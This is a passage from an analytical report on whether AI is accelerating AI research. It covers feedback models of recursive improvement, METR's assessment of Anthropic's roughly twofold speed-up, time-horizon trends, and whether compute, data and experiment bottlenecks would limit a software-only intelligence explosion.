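The task that AI can improve can also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the chip can do, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have a long way to go. Rapid gains in kernels would therefore be much weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration than equally rapid gains in training methods.

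### More copies or more capable copies

Jones's original model adds up all research effort as though it were interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

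Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result and can only partly replace one another. "Capability" means the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" means how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. The model holds the stock of chips fixed. Acceleration can then sustain itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two determines the pace.

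Efficiency alone is not enough because some tasks can only be done by people. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and has unlimited compute. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, the human researchers all move to the remaining half, and research becomes twice as fast. The limit is higher if a laboratory can partly replace a scarce kind of work with a plentiful one, for instance by running many experiments instead of relying on one expert judgement. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well one kind of work can replace another, the limit is about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

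Greater capability alone is not enough either, because compute limits how much work the AI can do. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of another 1,000. Even if its AI learns to do every task, the laboratory has the equivalent of at most 1,100 researchers. Learning more tasks only spreads the same compute over more work. To exceed 1,100, the laboratory must get more research out of each chip.

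In this model, progress can accelerate even though AI never takes over every task, provided that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks quickly enough. Tadepalli's calibration to recent data suggests that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the constraint, but it is very uncertain whether the capability and efficiency conditions both hold. The model covers only whether AI can replace human thinking, so even if both conditions hold, a shortage of compute for experiments or training could still prevent an acceleration.

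### Delays and temporary acceleration

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, which works like the k of Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor:

Reproduction number = gain × share passed on / rate at which research gets harder

The gain is how much a more capable AI could increase the productivity of later research. The share passed on is the part of that gain that gets through testing, human review and training to reach the next system. A reproduction number above 1 means each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. This is the same threshold as in the elasticity test, with the terms rearranged. In the worked example, research gets harder at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the reproduction number is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 for the weaker loop and 0.72 / 0.6 = 1.2 for the stronger one.

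The threshold therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. A laboratory whose engineers can review only half of what its AI produces could cross it by improving its review process, without a smarter model. Laboratories can also cross it together. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Their combined number is 1.1, so the pair accelerates although neither would alone.

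As in the reactor, the speed also depends on how long each cycle takes. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and a cycle takes half a year, an extra improvement can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 in a year. More staff or chips can bring progress closer to this limit, but only a higher reproduction number or a shorter cycle can raise the limit.

More staff and chips can make progress very fast even while the reproduction number stays below 1, so a steep rise in benchmark scores is poor evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying. A better test is whether each gain in research ability produces a larger gain in the next cycle.

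Burtsev illustrates the difference with simulations that start in 2026. Without any feedback from AI, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that never reaches 1, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With somewhat stronger feedback, the number rises slightly above 1 for a while and falls back below it before human-level AI arrives. Human-level AI then comes after 13 years and superintelligence after 25. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strengths of the feedback by hand. They do show that a loop can bring superintelligence forward by decades without ever sustaining itself.

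The acceleration eventually ends in all these simulations because Burtsev assumes that the current approach to AI has a limit and that research gets harder without bound as AI nears it. The reproduction number must therefore fall towards zero. A new approach could raise the limit and start another round of acceleration, so progress might come in bursts separated by slower periods.

### What an infinite result means

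If the total elasticity stays above 1 permanently, the standard model predicts that efficiency will become infinite at a definite date, about twelve and a half years after the start in the worked example. Ord compares this with physics, where an infinite result usually means the theory has stopped describing the real system. The model may fit well until shortly before that date, and over a huge range of capability, but something it leaves out must then keep efficiency finite.

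A ceiling on capability could end the acceleration. The best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or a lack of training data in some fields could each set a ceiling far below the limits of intelligence itself. The minimum time that Ord expects each cycle to take could also end the acceleration. Progress would then continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate before flattening as it approached a ceiling.

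Some infinities are harmless because they come from the choice of measure. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. That length could also become infinite for the kinds of task tested, and the model might still lack abilities such as learning continually from experience.

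Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity at a fixed date. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would outpace any exponential but still be finite on every future date. Ord therefore warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An elasticity above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but whether the elasticity is rising or falling and how much shorter the cycles can get matter just as much. Near the threshold, small measurement errors change the answer. In the worked example, an error of 0.2 in the estimated link from capability to new progress is enough to change the result from acceleration to fading.

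## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Whether the loop accelerates depends partly on how much new progress a 1% gain in AI capability brings, which nobody has directly measured. The available evidence is indirect, and concerns the research tasks that AI now does and how fast the resulting models improve. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in appearing to be far ahead. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in the company's account of its research, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

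### One cycle of AI research

An AI researcher chooses a question, such as whether cleaner training data would make a model better at long tasks. The researcher then writes the code for an experiment, runs it and judges the result. If the idea works, developers use it in training the next model. AI now does most of the coding and much of the experimental work, while people still choose most of the questions.

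Coding has changed the most. According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though a Claude model judged the results. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation, and Claude found the one debugging setting responsible in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two or three days.

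In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing and running programs) that rewrote its own program. It tested each new version on programming problems and kept an archive of earlier versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. But the underlying language model stayed the same, so the agent could improve only its tools and way of working. Newer models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench.

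Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and repeatedly rewrites and times it, trying to make it run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The improvement between the two models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself. That figure is a poor guide to speed-ups in real training runs, because it depends on how slow the original code was and leading companies have already optimised their own.

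Judging results and choosing the next step are harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen badly, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A second model, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model can therefore improve on some bad decisions, but a laboratory that let it make every decision would probably replace many good decisions with worse ones.

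AI has carried out nearly a whole research cycle on at least one problem. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not fully transfer to production-scale models. Agents also benefit greatly from a score they can check hundreds of times, which many research questions lack.

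AI has also begun to help train AI models. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a small helper model that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the company's Gemini model by 1%. But a large training run still occupies thousands of chips for months, and automating the staff's work does not shorten the computing time.

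The remaining step is choosing which question to study, which matters more as the other steps take less work. Anthropic's employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The company argues that poor judgement would be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument is plausible for the next few models but weaker for a long acceleration, which may need several big new ideas.

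### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A program can be longer without doing more, and writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code might mean for research. The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the extra code is as good as the old code, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the value of research is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else. The extra code would therefore multiply the value of research by √8, or about 2.8.

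The result hardly changes if other work is a tighter bottleneck than this model assumes. Researchers would then have moved time from coding to that work, so for the amount of code to rise eightfold, AI must have made coding more than eight times faster. The time saved would have made up for most of the tighter bottleneck's effect. If other work were an absolute bottleneck, the amount of code could not even have tripled.

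The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If today's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and estimates a gain of between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold. Researchers also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool at METR that draws a diagram of every task in a project. Kwa's central estimate of the gain from coding help alone is about 2.5-fold, though some of his colleagues disagree.

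A researcher who is 2.5 times as productive does not make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because many ideas have to wait for compute to test them. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

Pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take about a 3.5-fold gain.

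Staff give higher figures. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By Greenblatt's formula, that would more than double the pace of research. But in April Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as Anthropic thinks they did to some extent, or research depends even more on compute than the formula implies.

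People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is no guide to 2026, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording. METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

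### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models themselves improve avoids most of these problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, describes an unusually close look inside a leading AI company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic over eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

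They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published case for this rests on a capability index, Anthropic's version of one created by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability on the same scale. The index can score a new model that has taken only some of the tests, so researchers can drop benchmarks that have become too easy and still compare models released years apart.

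Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within METR's main analysis. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the company's own trend could be the better guide.

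*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The internal models make it harder to believe that there was a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, as someone could argue from the public models alone.

METR's evidence about the cause of the acceleration is weaker. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025.

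Compute for experiments matters as well as compute for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. For example, if labour and research compute both grow by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55% of the speed-up to labour, on a log scale. If METR's 80% covers both, AI labour's share is 44%.

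This is partly a question of how to assign credit, because the company might not have bought the extra compute if AI had not made its researchers faster. But it matters for judging whether the speed-up can sustain itself, since purchased compute is an outside input.

Readers cannot check much of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up mainly to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot verify its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to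 interpret it.

METR's judgement deserves some weight partly because its team had not expected a large acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had also forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR's finding also casts doubt on what Anthropic had told the public. In August 2026 the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

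The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its review and did not see the redacted evidence.

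### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra draws a further conclusion, that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The reasoning has three steps.

The first step is to separate better algorithms from more compute. In Cotra's model, capability depends on effective compute, which both increase. Genewein and colleagues put yearly growth at 3.75-fold for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, or 11.25-fold together. Doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or about 127-fold (11.25 × 11.25). If training compute still grows only 3.75-fold, algorithmic efficiency must grow about 34-fold instead of threefold. That would have taken 3.2 years at the old pace, so algorithms must be improving about 3.2 times as fast as before. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share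 of it are uncertain.

The second step separates the contribution of research labour from that of experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires the square of that increase in labour, or four to nine times as much.

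The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that improves its algorithms three times as fast also uses up the easy ideas three times as fast. Hiring and extra compute used to make up for the growing difficulty, but they are not growing three times as fast, so AI has to fill a gap that widens every month. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI has to increase labour about tenfold just to keep the pace doubled.

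This means ten times the speed, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in a day. Having ten times the staff would help less, because a team that large would spend much of its time coordinating and duplicating work. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but notes that it is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such reports have been unreliable, so the agreement adds little support for the estimate.

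The table repeats the first two steps with different assumptions, using growth rates from Genewein and colleagues. It leaves out the third step, which would raise every figure.

| Assumption | Gain in labour if algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold a year | Gain in labour if it used to grow sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is twice as fast, and labour and experiment compute are equally important | 10 | 7.5 |
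| Progress is only 1.8 times as fast because of AI | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Progress is twice as fast, with a labour exponent of 0.55 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Progress is twice as fast, with a labour exponent of 0.4 | 18 | 12 |
| Progress is twice as fast, and experiment compute rises above its old trend by the same factor as labour | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Two assumptions matter most. The tenfold gain shrinks to about threefold if the true acceleration is 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, or if Anthropic expanded its experiment compute as fast as AI expanded its research labour, a possibility Tadepalli raises. If research relies more on compute than on labour, the gain has to be larger than Cotra's estimate.

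The inference also assumes that a rise in the capability index reflects a rise in effective compute. Benjamin Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. If developers have become better at training for those tasks, the scores could rise faster than effective compute, and a smaller speed-up in the researchers' work would explain them.

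Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times in the spring of 2026, counting only help with coding. For the gain to reach ten by the autumn, AI would have to help a great deal with reading, planning and interpreting results, or the newer models would have to be much better. Both may be true, but a gain of between three and ten times fits the public evidence better than a confident figure of ten. Even a threefold gain would make research much faster. Cotra's further extrapolation, to superintelligence within a year, also requires the gains to compound.

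### Longer tasks and checkable answers

METR's time horizon is another sign of faster progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. The best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4 hours and 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 20 November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

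The earlier doubling time was seven months, so the pace has roughly doubled on this measure too. That doesn't show that AI caused the change. Epoch AI finds that several capability measures began to accelerate around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was doing much less of the research then. However, reasoning models can't easily explain METR's figure of 1.9, because they appeared before most of its baseline period.

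A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, and someone has to check which attempts failed. The figure therefore does not mean that the model can replace a researcher for three working days. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure for using unrealistic tasks, and points out that time horizons are much shorter if a model has to succeed 80% of the time. Time horizons are growing at a similar rate at both success levels, so this second objection applies more to what models can do today than to how quickly they are improving.

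A more basic problem is that benchmarks with checkable answers concentrate on the work where training is most effective. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a computer can score, and researchers prefer the same kind of task for benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and METR's conclusion about Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks.

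AI-written code can also pass automatic tests and still be far from useful, for example if it fixes a bug but is too messy for anyone to build on. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests on SWE-bench.

This problem affects AI research less than most sciences, because a computer can measure whether a training method reaches a given performance with less compute. In its November report, METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. But researchers have no quick test for whether a new line of work will matter in two years, and a company can use a great deal of compute finding out.

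### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI greatly speeds up research, new results should appear more often. In August 2026 METR looked for such an increase in public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm design, with January 2026 as the likely turning point.

The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 security vulnerabilities between January and early August 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Mathematics also seemed to be accelerating, though METR found this harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve several problems from well-known lists.

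METR examined seven records for algorithms, the kind most relevant to AI self-improvement, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The NanoGPT competition tests algorithmic efficiency almost directly, because people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level in the shortest time on fixed hardware. AI had made five credited contributions, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which is not exceptional compared with earlier improvements in that contest. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year.

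METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI set-up could beat the best known results on every optimisation problem they tried. One possible explanation is that people have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and much less on speeding up chess programs. Another is secrecy, since AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of its Fable 5 model can help develop frontier language models, so outsiders may have worse research assistants than the company's own staff.

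As with lines of code, the average value of discoveries can also fall as their number rises. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly recorded vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by only 10%. Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities months or years after disclosure, so the gap may narrow.

The public records are therefore compatible with a large speed-up inside the leading companies, but they don't confirm one. A better comparison will be possible once outsiders can freely do AI research with models as capable as those Anthropic had in October 2026. If those models are the main cause of the acceleration, progress in contests such as NanoGPT should then speed up too, at least where it doesn't depend on very large experiments.

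## Whether software improvement alone could sustain itself

Anthropic's research sped up while the company was also buying more compute, so its record doesn't show what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. This matters because acceleration from better methods alone would not have to wait for new chip factories or power stations.

### Does twice the research make software twice as good?

Suppose the world stopped adding chips and AI did all the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that whether progress accelerated would then depend on whether software quality, meaning algorithmic efficiency, at least doubled each time the total amount of research ever done doubled. The number of doublings in quality per doubling of research is usually written r.

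Suppose AI systems do 10 units of research a month, and all research so far adds up to 100 units. Doubling the total takes ten months, and doubling it again requires 200 more units. If r is 1, the AI workforce has doubled by then, so the 200 units also take ten months. If r is 2, the workforce has quadrupled and they take five months. If r is 0.5, it has grown by 41% and they take about fourteen months. These figures ignore growth within each period. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, which is equivalent to the elasticity test.

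Nobody can observe r directly, because AI doesn't yet do all the research. Researchers estimate it by comparing how many times research effort and software efficiency doubled over the same past years. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that Eth and Davidson consider these estimates too conservative, because they are based on the assumption that efficiency only triples each year.

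*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r in two ways. The first uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. This gave central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, with wide uncertainty, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

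Ho and Whitfill's other method used OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. Weighting the two by their shares of spending, they estimate that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, so r is just below 1. This r applies when staff and experiment compute grow together. If only the AI workforce grows, their preferred correction cuts r to a third of its value, bringing all their estimates below 1. Even if efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the OpenAI figures give an r of only about 0.7 after the correction.

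Both methods leave out research done elsewhere. OpenAI has drawn on academic work, for example, and academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Counting it would lower the estimated growth in research effort and so raise the estimate of r.

### How fast algorithms are improving

The estimates of r depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) have published estimates of this growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the statistical method behind Epoch AI's capability index. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports by far the fastest progress.

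| Source | Central estimate of the yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's own guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the averaging | 2 to 200 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Matching a level is easier than exceeding it, because a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger language model's capability with 3% of its training compute. This method reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it can't produce the first model at a new level.

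The data are also thin, because companies rarely disclose training compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that one comparison to a year implies a 244-million-fold improvement in efficiency. The more complex statistical models avoid such implausible results but often treat all companies as equally good at any given time. Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, one of the estimated rates of improvement could be up to nine times slower.

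Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated training compute more for recent models than for older ones, algorithms have improved faster than the published figures imply.

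This is good evidence that capability can rise quickly without ever-larger training runs. Research may nonetheless need more compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of that compute goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

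### Experiments that need compute

If a million AI researchers had to share today's chips, many might spend their time waiting for results. They could partly make up for this by thinking harder about which experiments to run. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra thinking can keep making up for scarce experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

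Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies responded by using about 2.6% more compute per employee for every 1% fall in its relative price. That is an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

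Their second model counts experiments instead of calculations. It assumes that ideas must be tested at close to the scale of the leading AI models, or at a fixed fraction of that scale. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies nevertheless devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

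Under the first model, a software explosion is possible if r is above 1. Under the second, it is possible only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The data aren't enough to choose between the models, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. But the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run depends on this ratio, so the second model can't be tested properly when the ratio is held constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of OpenAI's spending that suggests a very different ratio, although it may define research compute differently.

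The dataset also has only 27 observations, one per company per year, and chip prices, pay and model sizes mostly moved steadily in one direction. The first model relies on better data, but allowing for the size of training runs reverses its result, which should not happen if the model were correct.

Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and further research might improve these extrapolations. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. This would test the bottleneck much more directly than spending records can.

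### Improvements that need larger training runs

A shortage of compute could also limit the gains from good ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the key innovations and found that these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

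Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better at larger scales. In one comparison, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design in a training run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. Extending the trend to the size of leading models gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but this extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If it is roughly right, companies got much of their "algorithmic progress" by using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, and that kind of progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

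Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it above 100 has no effect.

They also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to do large training runs. An AI system with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that don't depend on large runs. The Claude models of 2026 make this more plausible, since they improved without enormous training runs. Ho, writing before those figures came out, concluded that a software explosion was less likely than he had thought but still possible.

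### Data

Better data may explain much of the rest. Companies have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text, text written by AI, and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The researcher Beren Millidge, cited in Epoch AI's article, argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. But filtering web text is probably a one-time gain, and Chan and colleagues report a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028.

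Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage of data where a computer can check the results, because models then make their own data by attempting problems. AI systems could also design the problems. This should work well for AI research, but a model learning biology may have to wait for a laboratory experiment, because AI-written text cannot replace the result.

### Human judgement

AI systems still fail at parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite GPT-6, which could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

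Running more copies of the same model doesn't easily make up for this. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model used in the public competition. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the easy improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact figures mean little.

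A more capable model might carry on where these agents stopped, so the experiment is stronger evidence against an explosion driven by more copies than against one driven by better models. AI systems' judgement also shows signs of improving. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, and that an automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the rest of the research.

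### Training each new model from scratch

Training runs of three months or more limit how often new generations can appear. Progress could still accelerate if each generation improved on the last by a larger amount, but the limit would keep years of progress from happening in a few weeks.

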